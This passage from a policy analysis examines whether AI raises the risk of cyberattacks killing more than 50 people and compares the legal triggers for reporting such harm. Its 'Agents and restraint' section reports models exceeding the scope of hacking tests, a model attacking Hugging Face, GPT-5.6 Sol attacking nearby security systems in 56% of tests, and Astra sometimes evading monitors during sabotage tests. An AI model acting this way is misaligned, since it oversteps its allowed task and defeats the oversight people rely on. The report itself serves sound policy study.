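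That result would be good evidence that the attack killed people but poor evidence that it killed more than 50. The estimate would have to be about 94 deaths for the whole interval to lie above 50. A court that asked only whether the attack more likely than not killed more than 50 people could accept a lower estimate. With an estimate of 62 and no other information, there would be about a 70% chance that the true number exceeded 50.

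Even this assumes that somebody does the study. The Medicare team's working paper came out almost two years after the last attack it covered, and its evidence was stronger because it covered 74 attacks at different times. With a single attack, a staff shortage or anything else that affected the chain that month could be mistaken for an effect of the ransomware.

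## Whether AI makes mass-casualty cyberattacks more likely

Capable AI probably makes it more likely that a cyberattack will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It gives more people the skill to attack and lets one attacker reach many targets at once. Nobody has shown how large the increase is. The state laws concern foreseeable risk, so the low death toll so far doesn't determine what developers should plan for. The reasons for the low toll are more informative, because AI weakens some of them much more than others.

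### Why so few people have died

The political scientist Thomas Rid gave the best-known explanation in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article that he expanded into a book the following year. Code, unlike a bomb, carries no energy of its own, so it can injure someone only through energy or danger already present in the target, such as a moving train or a tank under pressure. Rid knew of no cyberattack that had killed or injured anyone. He also argued that hacking can make conflict less violent, because a state that can disable a factory by computer doesn't have to bomb it.

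The International Committee of the Red Cross took a more cautious view in *The Potential Human Cost of Cyber Operations* (2019), its report on a meeting of experts. Based on the evidence at the time, it judged that the risk to people was not extremely high, but that health care was especially vulnerable. It also warned that only a few governments knew what the most advanced attackers could do.

Some of Rid's critics addressed a different question. John Stone's *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013) argued that an act of war needs force but doesn't have to kill anyone. That may be right, but it gives no reason to expect more deaths. Hospital ransomware is a better objection to Rid. It harms patients by taking away care, so the attacker doesn't need a tank or train, and the deaths are hard to see. Rid's argument explains the lack of explosions better than the lack of recorded hospital deaths.

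The toll is also low partly because criminals want payment, states fear retaliation, physical equipment is hard to control from a distance, and staff can often go back to working by hand.

### Criminals who want money

A gang that kills 60 patients earns no extra ransom and attracts far more attention from the police. The hackers in Düsseldorf gave up their decryption key once they learned they had hit a hospital. Criminals who want payment have good reason not to poison a city's water, but that motive protects hospitals much less, because the disruption that endangers patients also pushes the hospital to pay.

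AI increases the number of people who can carry out an attack, including those who want to kill. Until recently, someone able to break into a well-run network had usually spent years learning how, and most people with that training had a career to lose. This is changing quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's best score in one hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level hacking tasks set by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

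Companies that run their own models can refuse harmful requests and ban users, but they lose that control with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model 6–7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability as of October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of 4–7 months in July, compared with 6–10 months through most of 2025. It used different tests from Epoch AI's and an earlier model. The safeguards on open-weight models are weak. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

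Most of the new attackers will presumably want money too. If AI doubled the number of ransomware attacks on hospitals, total deaths might roughly double, but no single attack would necessarily come closer to causing 50 casualties. The few new attackers who want to kill people therefore matter more for the legal threshold than those who want money.

### States that fear retaliation

A government that killed 50 people in another country by hacking a dam could expect sanctions or a military response. Russia, China, Iran and the United States have therefore had reason to limit what their hackers do in peacetime. That reason is weaker in a war, when the two sides are already killing each other's people with missiles.

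AI probably changes less for large states than for criminals, because these states already employ skilled hackers. Its main effect may be to make their attacks harder to trace. If hundreds of groups could sabotage a power grid with a downloaded model, instead of only a few governments, investigators would have more suspects and a state would have a better chance of passing off its own attack as someone else's. The threat of retaliation also does little to deter a small group with no territory to defend. These points are inferences without direct evidence, since tests of hacking skill can't show how governments will behave.

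### Knowledge of physical equipment

To cause an explosion, an attacker who has broken into a chemical plant's computers still has to know which valve matters, what the operators will see and when the safety system will activate. Mistakes can end the attack, as the flaw in the Triton malware did in Saudi Arabia. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first, which few groups could do.

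AI can supply much of the knowledge. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) describes an AI system that ranked in the top ten in a 48-hour industrial security competition with more than 1,000 teams. The paper presents the results mainly as evidence about defence, such as analysing malware and tracing intrusions, but an attacker needs much of the same understanding.

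AISI has tested attacks more directly with a simulation called Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed it. The Decoder reported that both models got stuck on ordinary office computers before reaching the control system, so their failures are weak evidence that the industrial equipment was the obstacle.

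AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the whole simulation in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Even a 7% success rate would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying, though on a real network each failure might alert the defenders.

The simulation was easier to attack than a real plant because the model started with access to the network, there were no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The simulation also doesn't show that a model could injure anyone. Injuring someone at a real plant would usually require defeating a separate safety system as well. Although a model can read a stolen engineering manual in seconds, it can't easily rehearse an attack on a copy of the plant.

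These limits may not last, because the models are improving quickly. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, managed tasks of about 16 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which would take an expert eight hours or more.

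Newer models are stronger still. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that the OpenAI model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while its predecessor solved 34. If open-weight models stay 6–7 months behind, one that can complete Cooling Tower could be available to anyone around the end of 2026, and one comparable to Astra in the spring of 2027. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the latest gains on that schedule.

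### Many targets at once

An attack on one hospital couldn't reach the threshold through deaths alone, so an attacker would probably have to disable more than 100 hospitals at once. Unless the hospitals shared a weakness, this used to be very difficult because it took so much skilled labour. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over its simulated corporate network. At that rate, one person would need 2,800 hours, or 70 full-time weeks, to take over 140 separate networks. Copies of a model can work on all 140 at the same time.

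Cost is no longer much of an obstacle either. AISI's long test runs cost about $85 each with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. At the lower price, one run against each of 140 hospitals would cost about $6,400. Those runs would not necessarily succeed, since GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the 32-step simulation, even with no one defending the network.

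A court might also treat 140 separate break-ins as 140 incidents. An attack through a flaw in software that all the hospitals use fits the legal definition better, and AI is making such flaws easier to exploit. Software makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, which can reveal the flaw to attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, used such fixes to create working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

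The PHP flaws of October 2026 were a real-world test of how quickly wide exposure leads to harm. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before websites were patched. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

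This is mildly reassuring, because a flaw on so many computers did not immediately cause a disaster. However, five days is a short period, and some intruders stay hidden for months. Websites are also a poor proxy for hospital wards, because a site can close for a day without hurting anyone. The BBC could therefore restrict access safely in a way that an intensive care unit could not.

### Going back to manual work

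Staff who could open a valve or flip a breaker by hand limited the damage from the 2015 attack in Ukraine and the July 2026 attacks on American water systems. AI changes this protection least, because a model can't stop a worker from using a manual control that isn't connected to a computer.

But manual work requires enough people and enough time. A contractor who looks after ten small waterworks can't drive to all of them at once. An AI agent could also keep changing settings or locking out operators at any hour while they try to recover. Hospitals are worse off than waterworks because paper is a much poorer substitute for electronic records than a hand valve is for a motorised one, and patients still die at hospitals that have switched to paper.

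### Agents and restraint

Human attackers sometimes hold back, as the group that set fire to an Iranian steelworks said it had done. An AI agent told to shut down a network might not notice that the network belongs to a hospital, or might notice and continue. The state laws describe a similar case, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

Models have already attacked targets that no person chose, including Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that AISI had told it about 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of a hacking test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. These events took place in simulated networks and hurt no one, but they make it less plausible that an unsupervised agent will always stay within its task.

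A well-trained model could also show more restraint than a criminal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, that checked whether models given a very hard task would attack nearby security systems instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. When users tried to trick the models into helping with prohibited hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. A determined criminal would still sometimes get Astra's help, and can switch to an open-weight model that refuses almost nothing.

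Developers also monitor their agents and can stop them. OpenAI halts a flagged process in its research systems if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). But monitoring may miss some attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage.

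### What developers count as severe

OpenAI uses two very different casualty figures. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs when the company releases a model, defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. This framework uses the number from the California law but counts something different.

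| Source | Casualties | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths in a single incident | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |

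The Frontier Governance Framework refers to "fatalities" and leaves out serious injuries. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40 would exceed the legal threshold but not OpenAI's version of it. The document introduces the figure as one example of systemic risk, so OpenAI could still assess such an attack. The framework's wording on money is broader than the law's, because "losses" could include lost revenue.

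If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the Preparedness Framework's death threshold is about 40 times the statutory one. Cyberattacks are unlikely to kill that many people. At the Medicare study's published rates, 2,000 deaths would require an attack on roughly 4,400 average hospitals at once. At the death rate of the Texas storm, a blackout would have to affect more than 80 million people to cause as many deaths. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would also meet the framework's threshold, seems easier to reach.

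The framework's cyber levels don't mention deaths. A model is rated High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general instruction. For biological weapons, by contrast, the framework says a Critical model could contribute to "millions of deaths".

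OpenAI gave its Critical cyber rating for the first time in September 2026, to the model Astra. The published evidence consists of exploit tests. For example, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them to take control of the computer. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people an attack with Astra could hurt. The Frontier Governance Framework says the company estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from cyber offence, so it may have internal figures, but its three published cyber tiers describe only what a model can do.

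Other developers have used vaguer terms. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* tied its cyber threshold to additional harm on a severe scale, without giving a number.

Developers have good reason to measure a model's skill, because they can test whether it breaks into a browser but not how many patients would die if a hospital lost its records. But a skill rating alone can't show whether a model poses the risk the state laws describe. That risk also depends on how often successful break-ins cause casualties, which varies with backup systems, staffing and the weather.

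OpenAI may change these levels. eWeek reported that the company was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. OpenAI's September documents on Astra still used the cyber thresholds from April 2025.

### Forecasts of deaths

No expert appears to have published a forecast of how many people AI-assisted cyberattacks will kill. The closest models estimate other kinds of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI report, estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and the resulting harm, which it measures mainly in money.

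*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, models a malware attack that damages 50 generators and cuts power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. It estimates the economic loss at $243 billion to more than $1 trillion and predicts a rise in deaths, but gives no total. If people died at the same rate as in New York's 2003 blackout, about 1,000 of the 93 million would die. Some areas in the scenario lose power for weeks, so the toll could be much higher.

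SaferAI's approach can be adapted to the legal threshold with a simple equation:

*incidents per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × chance that a success causes more than 50 casualties*

To illustrate how the factors combine, using invented numbers, suppose that 100 groups each try to attack hospitals or infrastructure twice a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that one success in 1,000 causes more than 50 casualties.

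| Change | Incidents per year | Average wait | Chance of ten years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 100 years | 90% |
| Three times as many attackers, twice the success rate | 0.06 | 17 years | 55% |
| The same, and successes are five times as likely to cause more than 50 casualties | 0.30 | 3 years | 5% |

In the middle row, AI has made a mass-casualty attack six times as likely, yet ten years without one would still be slightly more likely than not. A few years without such an attack after capable models arrive would therefore be poor evidence that the risk had stayed the same. The last row is more worrying, and could come about if attackers learned to hit many hospitals through one supplier, or if more of them wanted to kill.

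### Whether defenders gain as much

AI also helps people find and fix flaws before attackers use them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the world is in a "defender's window", a brief period when defenders have an advantage. They can get the strongest closed models months before comparable open-weight ones appear. They also own the systems, so they can test them openly, and a single repair can protect every user. The PHP flaws support this argument, since security researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

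In the equation above, halving the chance of success would cancel out a doubling of attackers. A large software company could plausibly halve that chance by using AI to check all its code. If attackers and defenders had equally good models and equal budgets, defenders might gain more than attackers, because no attacker can use a flaw that is fixed before release.

A fix protects no one until someone installs it. Hospitals run scanners and other devices for many years, and a chemical plant may be able to update its controllers only when it shuts down for maintenance. Some of the American waterworks that hackers hit in July 2026 still used default passwords. Changing a password takes a few minutes and doesn't require AI, but someone has to know it needs changing and have time to do it.

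Defence will therefore probably keep up with attack at large technology companies and well-funded banks, but fall behind at small hospitals and town waterworks, where a failure is much more likely to kill people than a failure at a bank. So some of the most useful defences are cheap and old-fashioned, such as taking controllers off the public internet and making sure staff can still run the pumps by hand.

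## Other ways to write a trigger for physical harm from cyberattacks

A law on physical harm from cyberattacks can use a trigger other than 50 casualties. Existing laws and bills also use a single death, the disruption of an important service, or a dangerous event at an AI company before anyone is hurt.

The Synnovis attack is a useful test of these triggers because it clearly harmed patients but fell far below the 50-person threshold, with one death and at most 16 serious injuries. There is no evidence that an AI model took part. If a criminal had told a frontier model to carry out the same attack and left it unsupervised, the three state laws, on their most likely reading, would not have required the model's developer to report it.

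### One death

The main American computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows a longer prison sentence when an attack causes even one death. Someone who intentionally damages a computer without permission usually faces at most ten years in prison for a first offence. The maximum rises to 20 years if the attacker knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury, and to life if they knowingly or recklessly cause a death.

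This penalty would not apply to accidents, because the attacker must have meant to damage the computer. It would also have been hard to apply to the Düsseldorf hackers, even if the delay had killed the patient, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk and they apparently thought they were attacking a university. A gang that attacks a company testing blood for hospitals would find it harder to claim it was unaware of the risk.

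Proving causation would be harder in the Synnovis case. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a similar penalty for drug dealers whose customers die. A man died after taking heroin and other drugs, and experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The Court held that the heavier penalty did not apply merely because the heroin contributed to his death. If courts read the computer crime statute the same way, King's finding that a late blood test was one of several contributing factors would not be enough by itself to justify the heavier penalty.

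The UK's Computer Misuse Act is easier to satisfy. Since 2015, section 3ZA has made it an offence to intentionally or recklessly cause serious damage to human welfare through an unauthorised act on a computer. Such damage includes loss of life, illness, injury and disruption of health services. The maximum sentence is life if the damage involves death, illness or injury, and 14 years if it only disrupts services. The act does not have to be the main cause of the damage, and creating a significant risk of it is enough. A prosecutor could therefore charge the Synnovis hackers without proving that the patient would otherwise have lived.

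Even a one-death trigger could miss statistical deaths, because a court that required a named victim would count none of them. The British offence partly avoids this problem because a prosecutor can rely on the risk of death instead.

### Disrupted services

The American statute also lists lesser harms that make damaging a computer a more serious offence. One is the actual or potential impairment of even one person's medical examination, diagnosis, treatment or care. If the Synnovis attack had happened in the United States, it would have met this criterion on its first day, because doctors could not get blood tests. But a postponed check-up would count the same as a missed stroke. An AI law that used this criterion to define a catastrophe would cover almost every attack on a hospital.

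The European Union's AI Act is much stricter about disruption. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. According to CSIS, these include death or serious harm to one person, a serious cybersecurity breach, and "serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure". The duty normally starts at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. A voluntary code of practice gives developers two days to report such a disruption, five days for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health.

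The word "irreversible" seems to exclude most of the known attacks on infrastructure. Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours in 2015, and Braham's operators regained control of their pump the same day in July 2026. Synnovis fully restored its services after six months. A wrecked blast furnace would fit the wording better. The AI-run version of the Synnovis attack would probably still be reportable in Europe, first as a cybersecurity breach and later because of the death.

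The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), an American law of 2022, applies to organisations that suffer attacks, not to AI developers. These organisations will have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). An incident can be substantial even if the disruption is temporary and nobody is hurt. The act's examples include a disruption of operations through a compromised supplier. An American equivalent of Synnovis and the hospitals that relied on it might therefore have to report, if the final rule covers them.

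These duties are not yet in force. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA proposed a detailed rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

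Reports under CIRCIA would often not show that AI was involved, because a hospital knows which systems it lost but may not know that a model carried out the attack. The model's developer may be able to see what the model did, but not that patients missed their blood tests. Regulators would need information from both to learn that a model had harmed patients.

### No harm required

The federal FRONTIER Act keeps the 50-person definition of catastrophic risk but changes which incidents developers must report. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or loss of control of the model is a critical safety incident. The state laws count these events only if they lead to a death or bodily injury. Under the federal act, developers would have 72 hours to report an incident.

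This wording would very probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, because a model that escapes its test environment is out of control on almost any reading. The bill would also fix the problem with urgent warnings in the state laws by requiring developers to tell the police within 24 hours about an escape that put lives at risk, even if nobody had been hurt yet.

But the bill would probably not cover the Synnovis attack. The model would be doing what the criminal wanted, so the user would not have lost control of it. Nobody would have stolen its weights, and 17 casualties are too few to count as a materialized catastrophic risk on the stricter reading. The developer would have to report the attack only if the model had deceived the developer, or if a regulator took a very broad view of loss of control. The bill is therefore much better at revealing accidents at AI companies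 than deliberate attacks that hurt patients.

It could also produce some trivial reports, since an employee who opened a file of model weights without permission would count as having accessed them without authorisation. Developers would have good reason to report doubtful cases, because the penalty is up to $1 million per violation and each day of delay counts as a new violation. Unlike the state penalties, this penalty would also apply to smaller frontier developers.

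The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with the state laws. The draft had already dropped the requirement that critical safety incidents involve actual harm, but it gave developers 15 days to report and did not list deception by a model. It also did not require the casualties to come from a single incident, so casualties from all of a gang's attacks on hospitals could have been counted together. The July bill added deception, shortened the deadline and restored the words "single incident".

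After the Hugging Face hack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models and pushed for a committee session on the bill in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month.

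| Trigger | Would an AI-run Synnovis attack meet it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 casualties (state laws) | No | Misses smaller disasters and deaths that nobody can identify |
| One death (US computer crime statute) | Uncertain | Misses accidents and many deaths with several causes |
| Serious damage to human welfare, or a significant risk of it (UK) | Probably | Misses accidents |
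| Impaired medical care for one person (US computer crime statute) | Yes, on the first day | Treats minor and deadly delays alike |
| Serious incident (EU) | Probably, but not as a disruption | Disruption must be irreversible |
| Substantial cyber incident (CIRCIA) | Yes, once the rule is in force, if it covers the victims | May not reveal that AI was involved |
| Stolen weights or loss of control (FRONTIER Act) | Probably not | Misses most deliberate misuse |

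### A casualty count that protects developers

Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, used a casualty count to limit developers' liability instead of giving them duties. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it. An unsupervised cyberattack by the model would normally fit the second category.

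Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for critical harm if it met three conditions:

1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It published a transparency report when it released the model.

A developer with a similar safety protocol could satisfy the second and third conditions in other ways, for example by agreeing to follow the EU's requirements or letting a federal agency test its models. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore have avoided paying the victims anything.

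In a law that imposes duties, a higher threshold helps developers because fewer risks count, but in SB 3444 it would have helped victims because reaching the threshold could block their claims. If a model had caused 99 deaths, the families could have sued for negligence under ordinary law, but a 100th death could have blocked all of those suits. After an attack on a hospital chain, the developer would have had reason to argue that its model caused more deaths, perhaps citing a study that estimated deaths statistically, while the families argued that it caused fewer. The bill also did not require the casualties to come from a single incident, so a developer could have tried to add up casualties from several attacks.

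The Synnovis attack would not have triggered this protection unless it had also caused $1 billion in property damage. The patient's family could still have sued the developer, but would have had to prove negligence and causation.

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 4 February 2026, and OpenAI publicly supported it, PPC Land reported. It went to the Senate's committee on AI and social media two weeks later, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass because it took such a weak approach to corporate liability. There appears to be no record of either chamber passing it, and Illinois instead enacted SB 315 in July.

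According to Fortune, a competing Illinois bill, SB 3261, set its catastrophe threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries, but would also have made developers liable if a model caused the death, injury or severe emotional distress of one child.

### Arguments for a high count

Nobody appears to have published a defence of the number 50 itself, but some of the reasons people have given for keeping AI laws narrow also support a high casualty threshold.

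In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) approves of California's light-touch approach but notes that companies can comply by publishing documents that contain very little. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, praised it for focusing on "the handful of companies" that build the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Neither discusses casualty figures, but a high death threshold also narrows the law, by limiting it to extreme cases. If catastrophic risk started at one death, a developer would have to assess almost every crime that might involve its model, and its work on rare disasters could suffer.

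A number can also be clearer than a phrase such as "mass casualties" or "serious disruption". An explosion that kills 70 workers at a chemical plant clearly passes a threshold of 50. A numerical threshold is much harder to apply to hospital attacks, because even a good study may not establish whether the toll passed 50.

A high casualty threshold also keeps regulators from receiving more reports than they can read. This worry is common, and Mascellino notes that many comments on CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA asked for a narrower scope and less burden. But CISA estimated in 2024 that its rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, so the comparison is weak. A regulator that oversees a handful of AI developers could probably cope with a much lower threshold, especially if developers had to report only attacks to which their models materially contributed.

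### Arguments against a high count

The strongest objection to a threshold of 50 casualties is that it suits weapons better than hospital attacks. Doctors and police would quickly connect 51 deaths from a nerve agent, but the same number spread across a hospital chain could go unnoticed. This objection comes from the mortality research, not from a published critique of the laws.

Counting deaths also takes too long for a warning system. King's took a year after the Synnovis attack to confirm its patient's death, but the hospitals knew within hours that they had lost blood testing. A report based on the disruption could have helped other hospitals prepare for the same method of attack.

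Bullock writes that transparency and incident reporting should give the government and the public the information they need to understand how companies handle catastrophic risks. He loosely describes a critical safety incident as one in which weights are stolen or a model "does something scary". The state laws are narrower because most of their categories require someone to be hurt. A regulator that is told only about events with casualties will learn little from near misses, which are likely to be more common.

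These objections matter much less for planning than for reporting, because the exact number makes little difference to planning. A single law could keep the threshold of 50 for planning and use a lower one for reporting, as the FRONTIER Act does for stolen weights and loss of control.

Legislators could cover attacks like the one on Synnovis by adding a trigger based on disruption. For example, a developer might have to report a cyberattack within 72 hours of learning that its model had materially contributed to it, if the attack stopped a hospital from providing urgent care, or a utility from supplying safe water, for more than a day. This trigger would exclude brief website outages and would not require anyone to count deaths. It would still depend on someone discovering that the attacker had used the model, which may be impossible if the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computers.
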